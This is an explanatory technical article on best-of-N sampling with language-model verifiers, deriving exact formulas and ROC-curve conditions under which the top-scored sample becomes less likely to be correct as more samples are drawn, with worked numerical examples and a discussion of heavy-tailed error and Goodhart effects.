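# Why the top-scored sample is more likely to be wrong when more samples are drawn

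## Choosing the highest-scored of many samples

A large language model's output is partly random, so asking it the same question a hundred times produces many different answers. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers to one question, scores each one, and submits the answer with the highest score. The model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and the program that scores them without access to the true answer is the *verifier*. Developers use this method to improve accuracy by using more computation for each question instead of training a bigger model.

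If a single sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent samples is correct, called the *coverage*, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any p above zero, coverage approaches 1 as N grows. A generator that is right one time in ten reaches 65% coverage with ten samples and 99.5% with fifty. But the user receives only the top-scored answer, and that answer can become less likely to be correct as N grows past some value.

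In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed this effect in grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. They suspected that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Later verifiers differ widely in how their accuracy changes with more samples. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, tested seventeen on GSM8K, the same collection of grade-school problems, with 32, 64 and 128 samples per problem. With EurusPRM-Stage2, which scores a solution step by step, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 62.1% to 57.5%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which also scores step by step, it rose from 94.5% to 94.7% to 95.4%. The Eurus verifier also lost accuracy on two harder collections and gained on a fourth, AIME24, though that gain amounts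 to only two of thirty problems. So accuracy can decline well before 400 samples, or not decline at all in the range tested.

Several kinds of tool can serve as a verifier. A reward model is a neural network trained on labelled examples to output a quality score. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, had models score each answer from 0 to 10 five times and averaged the scores. For computer code, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish *ranking*, which picks the best of several candidates, from *verification*, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. Other writers call tools for either job verifiers. Drawing more samples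 doesn't make the chosen answer more likely to be wrong when the verifier is what Stroebl and colleagues call an oracle, such as a program that checks formal proofs. Any proof an oracle accepts is valid, so extra samples can't lead it to accept an invalid one.

### One question, ten answers

Suppose a generator has only ten possible answers to a question, each equally likely on every draw. Four of them are right, so a single sample is correct 40% of the time. The verifier gives the answers the scores below. The three columns on the right show what happens if the verifier accepts every answer that scores at least as high as the one in that row.

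| Answer | Score | Truth | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | wrong | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | right | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 50% |
| C | 0.85 | right | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 67% |
| D | 0.80 | right | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% |
| E | 0.70 | wrong | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 60% |
| F | 0.60 | right | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 67% |
| G | 0.50 | wrong | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 57% |
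| H | 0.40 | wrong | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 50% |
| I | 0.30 | wrong | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 44% |
| J | 0.20 | wrong | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 40% |

Take a threshold of 0.80. The verifier accepts A, B, C and D, and three of those four are right, so its *precision* is 75%. Answer A is a *false positive*, a wrong answer that gets through. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here one in six, or 17%. That is not the same number as one minus precision (25%), which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The two can drift very far apart. If the generator wrote a hundred wrong answers for every right one, and the verifier went on accepting 17% of the wrong and 75% of the right, precision would drop to about 4%. (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use "precision" more loosely, for how often one can identify the correct samples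 in a collection.)

One way to use a threshold is to keep drawing until an answer clears it, then submit that answer. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Its accuracy equals the precision at the threshold, and it takes more draws when the verifier accepts fewer answers. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the average from two and a half draws to ten, and the search then always returns answer A.

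The *local precision*, the share of correct answers among samples with a given score, falls from 100% at a score of 0.90 to zero at 0.95. Real verifiers often produce nearly continuous scores, and then the useful quantity is the share of correct answers within a narrow band of scores. Ordinary precision averages over everything above the threshold, so it can be fairly high even when the samples with the very highest scores are wrong.

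The *ROC curve* plots the share of right answers accepted, on the vertical axis, against the share of wrong answers accepted, on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. As the threshold comes down for the ten answers, the curve first runs along the horizontal axis, because the first answer accepted is wrong. It then rises almost vertically as B, C and D are accepted. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-N on a question can fall as N increases only if the ROC curve is non-concave, which means that it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold comes down. The curve for the ten answers is non-concave because it starts flat and then climbs.

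The area under this curve, the *AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. The right answer wins 19 of the 24 such pairs in the table, so the AUC is 0.79. With two draws, both answers are right 16% of the time, and one is right and the other wrong 48% of the time. In the mixed case the verifier picks the right one with probability 0.79, so the chosen answer is right 54% of the time, against 40% for a single draw. In general, as Dorner and colleagues show, going from one sample to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1), which is a gain whenever the AUC is above one half. An AUC of 0.79 is therefore decent for two samples, but the AUC is an average over all pairs and carries very little information about which answers rank at the top of a long list.

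### Stalls, inflated scores and declines

People who write that best-of-N "stops working" can mean any of three things, and only one of them is a decline in accuracy.

The accuracy of the selected answers can stall while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, keeps rising. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers with a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

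*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treats the chance of success as the product of two factors: the chance that a correct candidate exists, and the chance that the system then selects it. Dividing Brown and colleagues' accuracy figures by the first factor gives the second. Among problems with at least one correct candidate, the method chose correctly about 49% of the time at 100 samples and about 42% at 10,000. A plot of this second factor alone would show a decline, but overall accuracy rose by nearly a percentage point because the newly solvable problems slightly more than made up for the worse selection.

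With a pass/fail verifier, accuracy can permanently stop improving. If the system picks at random among accepted answers, its accuracy on a question is the verifier's precision (the probability that an accepted answer is correct) multiplied by the probability that the verifier has accepted at least one answer. Drawing more samples raises the second probability toward 1, so accuracy levels off at the precision.

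The winner's score can also overstate its quality while accuracy still improves. If the scores in the table are read as probabilities of being correct, the submitted answer has an average score of 0.62 and an accuracy of 40% with one draw. With three draws, the average winning score is 0.83 and accuracy is 57%. The gap between score and accuracy grows from 22 to 25 percentage points, but the user is still better off with three draws. The inflation is therefore a good reason to avoid quoting the score, but not a reason to stop sampling.

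Accuracy itself can also fall as more samples are drawn. With the same ten answers, it drops from 57% at three draws to 53% at five, 34% at ten and 12% at twenty (calculated with an exact formula). Coverage is above 99% at ten draws, and the generator still produces right answers at the same rate. Accuracy falls because answer A, which is wrong, outscores every other answer and is more likely to appear when there are more draws. With twenty draws, A appears 88% of the time.

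Accuracy does not always rise before it falls. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) lists four typical patterns, which are steady improvement, improvement after an initial dip, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall from the start. Whether accuracy rises or falls from one sample to two depends on whether right answers usually score higher than wrong ones. Its direction at very large N depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the very highest scores. A verifier can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as with the ten answers, where the AUC is well above one half but the top-scored answer is wrong.

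### The same verifier, a rarer band of scores

The verifier works the same way at any N. It gives answer A a score of 0.95 whether A is the only candidate or one of a thousand. But N changes which of the verifier's judgements affect what the system submits. A single sample is submitted whatever its score, while the choice among many samples depends on the few highest scores, and nearly all the others serve only to rule out their answers.

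If no two scores tie, then on average one in N + 1 fresh samples would outscore the best of N. For nine samples that is the top tenth of the generator's output, and for 400 it is about the top quarter of one percent. A verifier might judge most answers very well but judge answers in that top fraction poorly, and a test of its average accuracy on a few thousand typical answers would include very few of them. The 2021 verifier may be an example. Cobbe and colleagues trained it on 100 solutions per problem and then used it to choose from more than 100, so it was selecting solutions rarer than most training problems could have supplied.

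Iyengar argues that selecting the top score replaces the average precision among accepted answers with the local precision at the top of the score distribution. Which is higher is an empirical question. If wrong answers become rare faster than right ones as scores rise, each extra sample makes the top-scored answer more likely to be right. If right answers become rare faster, accuracy must eventually fall from its peak.

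Experiments with few samples can easily miss differences between verifiers. For one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, and had several models act as verifiers. Best-of-N accuracy was almost identical across the verifiers up to three samples, then diverged. The verifiers largely agreed on ordinary answers, so they performed alike as long as the top-scored answer was an ordinary one.

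### What the standard analysis assumes

The mathematics of best-of-N takes each sample to be either right or wrong, and it rests on three further assumptions.

This section considers one question at a time because questions vary widely in difficulty, and averages over them behave in ways that no single question does. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of problems. The per-problem success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A flat accuracy curve for a whole benchmark can also hide falling accuracy on some questions if accuracy rises on others.

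Samples are independent given the question. The generator gets the same prompt each time, with fresh randomness and no access to its other attempts. Brown and colleagues collected their answers this way, so the assumption is realistic for plain repeated sampling. It fails for systems that revise an earlier attempt after feedback. Independent samples can still repeat the same error, because a generator that is likely to make a particular mistake on a question will make it in many of them.

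The verifier and the generator both stay fixed, with no retraining. The verifier's score for an answer depends on the question and the answer, not on the number of samples N or the other candidates. The scores can vary slightly between readings, as long as each answer gets its own independent reading. Majority voting doesn't fit this setup because an answer's standing depends on how many other samples agree with it.

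## An exact formula for the accuracy of the top-scored sample

With independent samples and a fixed verifier, best-of-N accuracy on a question depends on only two lists of numbers. Both lists come from sorting the generator's possible answers by score into k bands, numbered from lowest to highest. A band can be a single score, as with a judge that grades in whole points, or a range of scores narrow enough that the share of right answers hardly varies within it. The first list gives, for each band j, the chance q_j that one sample scores in band j or lower. The second gives the band's local precision w_j, the share of its answers that are right.

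The highest of N scores lies in band j or lower exactly when all N scores do. Since the samples are independent, the probability of this is q_j^N. This includes the cases where all N scores lie in band j−1 or lower, which have probability q_(j−1)^N. The top-scored sample therefore comes from band j with probability q_j^N − q_(j−1)^N, where q_0 is zero.

A winner from band j is right with probability w_j. The fact that no sample landed in a higher band carries no information about which answers inside band j are right, and if several samples share the band, the system picks one of them at random. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up the bands gives the formula, which Iyengar states and proves in this form:

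accuracy with N samples = sum over j of w_j × (q_j^N − q_(j−1)^N)

We can check the formula on the ten answers from the earlier example. Each answer is its own band, and q_j rises in steps of one tenth. With three draws, the right answers B, C, D and F win with probabilities 0.217, 0.169, 0.127 and 0.061, which add up to the 57% given earlier.

The formula builds on an older result from *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-N. *BOND* derived the exact probability that best-of-N returns each possible output when ties go to the earliest sample. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) breaks ties at random and gets the same probabilities. Under either rule, selection multiplies the probability of an answer in band j by (q_j^N − q_(j−1)^N)/(q_j − q_(j−1)), which is never larger than N. So a wrong answer that the generator writes once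 in a million samples has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected by best-of-1,000, even if the verifier gives it a perfect score.

### The gain from one more sample

Suppose the system already has N samples and draws another. The winner moves to a higher band only if the new sample lands above all the earlier ones. Take the boundary between band j and band j+1. The winner crosses it if the first N samples all lie in band j or lower, which has probability q_j^N, and the new one lies above, which has probability 1 − q_j. Crossing it changes the winner's chance of being right by w_(j+1) − w_j. A new sample can jump several bands at once, but then it crosses every boundary in between and the changes add up. So:

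gain from one more sample = sum over j of (w_(j+1) − w_j) × (1 − q_j) × q_j^N

The sum runs over the k − 1 boundaries. (Subtracting the accuracy formula at N from the one at N + 1 and regrouping the terms gives the same thing.)

The last two factors are never negative, so the sign of each term depends only on whether local precision rises or falls at that boundary. If local precision never falls as the score rises, accuracy never falls as N rises. Even a poor verifier can meet this condition. For example, one that assigns scores at random has the same local precision in every band, so best-of-N has the accuracy of a single sample at every N.

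For large N, the highest boundary matters most, because q_j^N shrinks more slowly the closer q_j is to 1. If the top band is less precise than the band just below it, accuracy must eventually fall as N grows, however small the top band is. Every q_j^N goes to zero except the last, which is always 1, so the accuracy of best-of-N approaches w_k, the precision of the verifier's top band.

A drop in local precision below the top scores can be harmless. Suppose the bottom 50% of samples have precision 0.10, the next 40% have 0.60, the next 5% have 0.55 and the top 5% have 0.90. The drop from 0.60 to 0.55 subtracts 0.005 × 0.9^N from the gain from drawing one more sample, but the rise to 0.90 adds 0.0175 × 0.95^N, which is larger at every N, so accuracy keeps rising toward 0.90. A drop in local precision is therefore necessary for accuracy to decline, but it is sufficient only at the top.

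The number of times the accuracy curve can change direction is also limited. The gain is a sum of exponentials in N, so by a version of Descartes' rule of signs it can't change sign more often than local precision changes direction as the score rises. If local precision rises and then falls, accuracy has at most one peak. The four patterns that Yano and colleagues list are all the ways a curve can move with at most one turn.

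Whether local precision can fall depends on the verifier's errors. A common model treats the score as the answer's true quality plus independent noise. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, in this model, *log-concave* noise is the only kind of noise for which a higher score never implies lower expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality over a bounded range. Noise is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upward, as with the normal distribution. For any other noise, there is some question with just two levels of quality, such as right and wrong, on which expected quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

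### Three bands, with the worst one on top

Best-of-N fails at large N on a question where the bottom 50% of samples by score have a local precision of 0.10, the next 49.9% have 0.60, and the top 0.1% are all wrong. The values of q_j are then 0.5, 0.999 and 1, and the accuracy formula simplifies to 0.6 × 0.999^N − 0.5 × 0.5^N.

| Samples | Winner from bottom band | Winner from middle band | Winner from top band | Accuracy |
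|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 47.4% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 98.9% | 0.9% | 59.4% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 22.1% |

Each extra draw halves the risk of submitting an answer from the bottom band, so the first few samples nearly eliminate it. Each draw also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a top-band answer, which is then submitted because it scores highest.

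In the gain formula, the two effects are 0.25 × 0.5^N and −0.0006 × 0.999^N. Going from eight samples to nine, the first adds 0.00098 to accuracy and the second subtracts 0.00060, so accuracy still rises slightly. Going from nine to ten, the first adds 0.00049 and the second has barely changed, so accuracy starts to fall. The peak is therefore at nine samples, and its position depends on how rare the bad band is. Accuracy falls much more slowly than it rose. It drops by only five percentage points between 9 and 100 samples, and best-of-N doesn't do worse than a single draw until about 540 samples.

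The AUC of this verifier looks respectable at about 0.77, and the wrong answers in the top band barely affect it. They make up only 0.15% of all the wrong answers, so moving them anywhere else in the ranking would change the AUC by at most 0.0015. If all the top-band answers were right instead of wrong, the AUC would rise from 0.774 to 0.775 and accuracy at nine samples would rise from 59% to 60%, but accuracy at 1,000 samples would rise from 22% to 85%.

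The gain formula shows why. In the gain from the second sample, which depends on the AUC, the boundary below the top band contributes −0.0006 and the lower boundary contributes +0.125, so the AUC mostly measures how well the verifier separates the bottom half from the rest. By 1,000 samples, the lower boundary's contribution is zero for any practical purpose and the tiny negative term is all that remains. Better measurement of the AUC wouldn't help with this, since even its exact value is compatible with both outcomes. (Accuracies at small N have a similar weakness as a guide to large N, as Dorner and colleagues prove.)

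Predicting accuracy at large N therefore requires knowing the upper tail of the score distribution, and assuming a convenient shape for it is risky. Iyengar predicted best-of-N results on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues for coding agents to fix. His estimates were about 5 percentage points too high when he used the tails he had observed, and about 7 points too low when he assumed normal tails instead.

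### Computing the curve from a pool of samples

In practice, q_j and w_j have to be estimated from scored and labelled samples. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, does this without simulating any draws. Its method ranks a pool of n labelled samples for one prompt by score, highest first. If best-of-N draws N of them without replacement, the sample at rank j has the top score when it is drawn and the other N − 1 all rank below it. The probability of this is C(n − j, N − 1)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimated accuracy of the top-scored sample is the average of the right-or-wrong labels, weighted by these probabilities, with tied samples each given the average of their labels.

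The exact formula removes the noise from picking random subsets, but not the noise from the pool itself. With a pool of 1,000 samples from the three-band question, the only subset of size N = 1,000 is the whole pool. The estimated accuracy is about 0.60 for the roughly 37% of pools that contain no top-band answer, and zero for the other 63%. The average over many pools is 0.22, which is correct, but no single pool gives an estimate near it. At N = 100 the same pool is much more informative, because the estimate averages over a huge number of different subsets.

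### The same law on the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold through each band adds one straight segment to the ROC curve. The segment's slope is a likelihood ratio, the band's share of all right answers divided by its share of all wrong ones (*Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, 2013).

If a segment has slope s and a single sample is right with probability p, the band's local precision is

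w = s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

A steeper segment always means a more precise band. So if local precision never falls as the score rises, the segments never get steeper as the threshold is lowered, and the curve is concave. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that the two conditions are equivalent for both continuous and discrete scores. In the three-band example, the slopes from left to right are 0, 2.79 and 0.21. The curve is flat for the first 0.15% of the horizontal axis and then climbs. This flat start causes the whole decline, though it is too short to notice on an ordinary plot.

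Dorner and colleagues write best-of-N accuracy as an integral over this curve. Let T(F) be the share of right answers accepted at the threshold where the verifier accepts a share F of the wrong ones. The chance that a single sample falls below that threshold is

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

and for two or more samples,

accuracy with N samples = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1

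The integral adds up the ways a wrong answer can get the top score. Each sample is wrong with probability 1 − p. If its score equals the threshold with false-positive rate F, the other N − 1 samples all score lower with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). A randomly chosen wrong answer is equally likely to fall at any F between 0 and 1, so the formula averages over F. It multiplies by N because any of the N samples could be the wrong answer with the top score. For a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1, and the formula reduces to the coverage.

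On a straight segment of the curve, ψ changes at a constant rate, and the integral over the segment, multiplied by the factors in front of it, equals (1 − w_j)(q_j^N − q_(j−1)^N). This is the chance that the winner comes from band j and is wrong. Adding these chances over all segments and subtracting the total from 1 gives the band formula again.

Iyengar gives a third version for continuous scores, which adds up the cases where the top-scored sample is right instead of those where it is wrong. It is N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)], where Y is the score of a random right answer, H(y) is the chance that a sample scores y or lower, and E denotes an average. The advantage of the ROC version is that it doesn't depend on the units of the score. Squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change their ranking, so the ROC curve and best-of-N accuracy stay the same.

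For large N, ψ(F)^(N−1) is close to zero except where F is tiny, so only the start of the curve matters. If the curve starts at zero and is smooth there, with slope T′(0), accuracy tends to

T′(0) × p / (T′(0) × p + 1 − p)

This is the conversion from slope to local precision, applied at the top of the score range. If the curve's starting slope is 1, accuracy tends to p, the accuracy of a single sample. If the slope is smaller, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking an answer at random. If some right answers score above every wrong one, the curve starts with a vertical jump and accuracy tends to 1, even if those answers are rare.

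The smoothness condition matters for continuous scores. Without it, local precision could keep swinging up and down as scores approach their maximum, and Iyengar points out that the formula then gives no ceiling of this kind. This can't happen with a finite number of bands, because there is always a top band.

### Thresholds, and repairing the order of the bands

If the system instead keeps drawing until an answer clears a threshold, its accuracy is the precision at that threshold, T(F) × p / (T(F) × p + F × (1 − p)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by F shows that this accuracy depends on the curve only through the ratio T(F)/F. As the threshold gets stricter, F goes to zero and the ratio approaches the starting slope T′(0). Dorner and colleagues show that threshold selection therefore has the same limit as best-of-N. Switching between the methods doesn't help if the very highest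 scores belong to wrong answers.

Away from the limit, the two methods can differ a lot. In the three-band example, a threshold that accepts the top two bands is 59.9% accurate and takes two draws on average. Best-of-2 is 47.4% accurate, and best-of-N does not exceed 59.4% at any N. Dorner and colleagues prove that for a concave curve, threshold selection is always at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average number of draws.

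Concavity is essential here. A threshold that accepts only the top band takes 1,000 draws on average and is always wrong. Best-of-1,000 is right 22% of the time, because a thousand draws often contain no top-band answer, and it then submits one from the middle band. But a threshold set at the middle band can stay there, and the search will stop after a couple of draws. Best-of-N has only N to set, and raising N always moves the selection further up the score range.

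Another option is to change the verifier so that it gives the top two bands the same score. Best-of-N would then choose among their answers at random, and accuracy would rise steadily toward the merged band's precision of 0.599 instead of falling to zero. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) describes the general procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring scores that are out of order until none remain. The resulting ROC curve is the *concave hull* of the original, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. It is the best ROC curve that randomly mixing the existing verifier's thresholds can achieve.

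Finding the out-of-order bands requires labels for a reasonable number of answers in each band, including the rarest. Anyone with such labels for a single question already knows which answers are right, so the repair is useful only if the same score range is unreliable on many questions and labels from old questions apply to new ones.

Merging can also hide a problem when people use it to analyse a verifier without changing the verifier itself. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* notes that empirical ROC curves are typically not concave. Some of this is bound to be chance, since a band with few samples can easily look better or worse than it is. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* assumes that the true curve is concave and fits the data under that constraint. That may be sensible for many diagnostic tests, but for best-of-N the constraint rules out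 a fall in accuracy before the data are examined. In the three-band example, the constrained fit would merge the top two bands and remove the flat start, so the fitted curve would predict that accuracy never falls.

### From one question to a benchmark

Published results are nearly always averages over hundreds of questions. When the number of samples goes from N to N + 1, the change in average accuracy is the average of the changes on the individual questions. So if benchmark accuracy falls, and the fall isn't sampling noise, accuracy must be falling on at least one question, and on that question local precision must fall at some point as the sample's score rises. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw past 400 samples therefore can't be a side effect of mixing easy and hard problems.

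A benchmark score can rise even when accuracy falls on some of the questions. If an extra batch of samples raises accuracy by one percentage point on each of 90 questions and lowers it by five points on each of the other 10, the score goes up by 0.4 points.

Accuracies can be averaged across questions, but scores should not be pooled. A single ROC curve drawn from the pooled answers to many questions can mislead in either direction. Suppose a verifier gives answers to an easy question scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and those answers are right 80% and 90% of the time. It gives answers to a hard question scores of 0.7 and 0.9, and those are right 10% and 20% of the time. In the pooled data, local precision falls from 90% to 10% between scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Yet accuracy rises with N on both questions, because best-of-N compares only answers to the same question.

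Pooling can also make a verifier look better than it is. In Iyengar's data from SWE-Bench Verified, the verifier gave higher average scores on the issues that the agent solved more often. This raised the pooled AUC, but recognising easy issues doesn't help the verifier choose between two attempts at the same issue. The pooled AUC was 0.79, while the AUC within issues was 0.75.

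## Error tails: which answers hold the highest scores

As N grows, best-of-N accuracy on a question approaches the local precision of the very highest scores. To see what sets that number, suppose that every right answer has a true quality of d, every wrong answer has a true quality of 0, and the verifier's score is the true quality plus a random error. Let g(x) be the density of the errors, meaning how common errors of size x are. A wrong answer gets a score of y when its error is y, while a right answer needs an error of only y − d. If a single sample is right with probability p, then among answers with score y,

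odds of being right = p/(1 − p) × g(y − d)/g(y)

and local precision is the odds divided by one plus the odds. This is Iyengar's expression for local precision, applied to errors of a single shape. The first factor is the same at every score. The second compares how common errors of size y − d are with how common errors of size y are. At high scores both errors are extreme, and the ratio measures how much the right answers' head start of d is still worth.

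### Three error shapes

With p = 0.3, d = 1 and normal errors of standard deviation 1, the ratio is e^(y − 1/2), so each extra point of score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.7. Local precision is 66% at a score of 2, 84% at 3 and 97% at 5, and it approaches 100% as the score rises. The normal density falls increasingly fast in the tail, where an error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4.

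The density of exponential errors shrinks by a constant factor for each unit of distance from zero. Suppose that factor is e in both directions (a scale of 1). For any score above 1, the ratio is then exactly e^d, or 2.72. The odds are 0.43 × 2.72 = 1.16, which gives a local precision of 54%, and higher scores don't improve it. This maximum depends on the size of the head start relative to the scale of the errors. With d = 3 it would be 90%.

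Power-law errors have heavy tails, meaning that their density falls as a fixed power of their size, more slowly than any exponential. In Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, the density of large errors falls roughly as the inverse fourth power of their size. A wrong answer that scores 100 has an error of 100, while a right answer with the same score has an error of 99, which is only 4% more common, so the right answer's head start barely matters at high scores. Local precision rises to 57% at a score of 2.3, then drops to 39% at 10 and 31% at 100, and approaches p as the score grows.

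The exact formula for best-of-N turns these densities into accuracies:

| Samples | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 64% | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 84% | 54% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Limit | 100% | 54% | 30% |

The exponential and power-law columns agree to the nearest percentage point at ten samples, so an experiment of that size could not distinguish them. With power-law errors, accuracy peaks between ten and twenty samples.

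The power-law column never goes below 30%, and this is true for errors of any shape, as long as the shape is the same for right and wrong answers. Since the right answers' scores are the wrong answers' scores shifted upwards, every threshold accepts at least as large a share of the right answers as of the wrong ones. The ROC curve therefore never dips below the diagonal. A curve on the diagonal gives an accuracy of p at every N, and a higher curve can only do better. So when the tails are equally heavy, drawing extra samples may not improve accuracy, but it can't make the chosen answer less likely to be right than a single random one.

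### When wrong answers have the wider spread

For accuracy to end up below p, wrong answers must be over-represented among the highest scores. This can happen when their errors have the same kind of tail as those of right answers but a larger scale. Suppose the errors of wrong answers follow the same t-distribution but are twice as large. Errors of any given extreme size are then eight times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and the limit of accuracy drops from 30% to 5%. If the density of errors falls as a lower power of error size for wrong answers than for right ones, the limit is zero, however large d is.

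Heavy tails aren't needed at all. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The ratio of the two densities is

1.5 × exp(y²/4.5 − (y − 1)²/2)

The exponent is a downward-opening parabola that peaks at y = 1.8, so local precision is highest at a score of 1.8 whatever the value of p. With p = 0.3, local precision is 28% at a score of 0, 49% at 1.8, 39% at 3, 20% at 4 and 5% at 5. An answer that scores above about 3.5 is less likely to be right than a random sample. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for right answers but only 3.3 above the mean for wrong ones. At such high scores, the wider spread of wrong answers' scores outweighs the higher mean of right answers' scores.

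This verifier has an AUC of 0.71. Best-of-N accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to 39% with two and peaks at about 44% near six. It then falls to about 26% by 100 samples, which is worse than a single draw, and to under 10% by 1,000. With normal errors of equal spread and the same d, accuracy at 1,000 samples was 92%.

This is consistent with the theorem about log-concave noise in *Whether or Where?*. Both normal distributions here are log-concave, but the theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of true quality, and here wrong answers have noisier scores than right ones. That seems a fairly natural way for a verifier to fail, since there are usually more ways for an answer to be wrong than right, and some wrong answers look absurd while others look excellent.

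If scores are normally distributed and those of correct answers have the wider spread, correct answers dominate the top scores even when their average score is lower. In that lower-average case, the verifier's AUC would be below one half, so choosing the higher-scored of two samples would be less accurate than drawing one, but accuracy would approach 100% as more samples were drawn.

### Rescaling changes nothing, clipping does

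Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so if the power-law scores were passed through a logistic function, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, best-of-1,000 would still be right 38% of the time. Rescaling multiplies the densities of right and wrong answers by the same factor at each score, so their ratio doesn't change.

A judge that grades from 0 to 10 gives bounded scores, which have no tails in the usual sense, but its top-scored answer can still become less likely to be right as more samples are drawn. The tail of the error matters only on the scale where the score is quality plus error. The ratio of right to wrong answers among the top-ranked samples does not change under any rescaling that preserves the ranking.

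Clipping the scores is different because it creates ties. If the verifier reports every score above 1.5 as 1.5, those answers form one band, and best-of-N chooses among them at random. In the power-law example, 55% of the answers in this band are correct, so accuracy levels off at 55% instead of falling back to 30%. Clipping works for the same reason as merging bands that are out of order, and it also requires knowing the score above which precision starts to fall.

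Rescaling does matter when developers use the score to train a model, because training responds to the size of the rewards as well as their order. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note that researchers training game-playing agents routinely clip changes in the Atari score to the range from −1 to 1. But they warn that clipping would remove any incentive for a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed, to take huge gains and losses into account.

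### What the theorems assume

*Catastrophic Goodhart* is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn more reward from a reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can reach an average reward as high as you like, at a KL divergence as small as you like, by producing enormously rewarded outputs on rare occasions. Best-of-N is more limited because it multiplies the probability of an answer by at most N.

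Two of their other theorems are closer to best-of-N. They describe how average true quality changes as the threshold rises in a system that accepts an output at random from those scoring above a threshold. At a very high threshold, only the top of the score distribution matters, as in best-of-N with very large N. In both theorems the score is the true quality plus an independent error, but quality can be any number, not just one of two values.

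The first theorem covers errors that are *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent subexponential errors exceeds a very high threshold twice as often as one error does, so an extreme total almost always comes from a single huge error. Power-law and lognormal distributions are both subexponential. The theorem also requires the true quality to have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these conditions, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the average quality of all outputs. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that selection doesn't improve average quality. This is the continuous version of accuracy falling back to p, and their best-of-N simulations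 with artificial distributions mostly show the same rise and fall.

The second theorem covers errors whose tail eventually falls faster than any exponential, as the normal distribution's does. With such errors, if the true quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted outputs grows without limit. Exponential errors meet neither theorem's condition, which is consistent with the plateau they produce.

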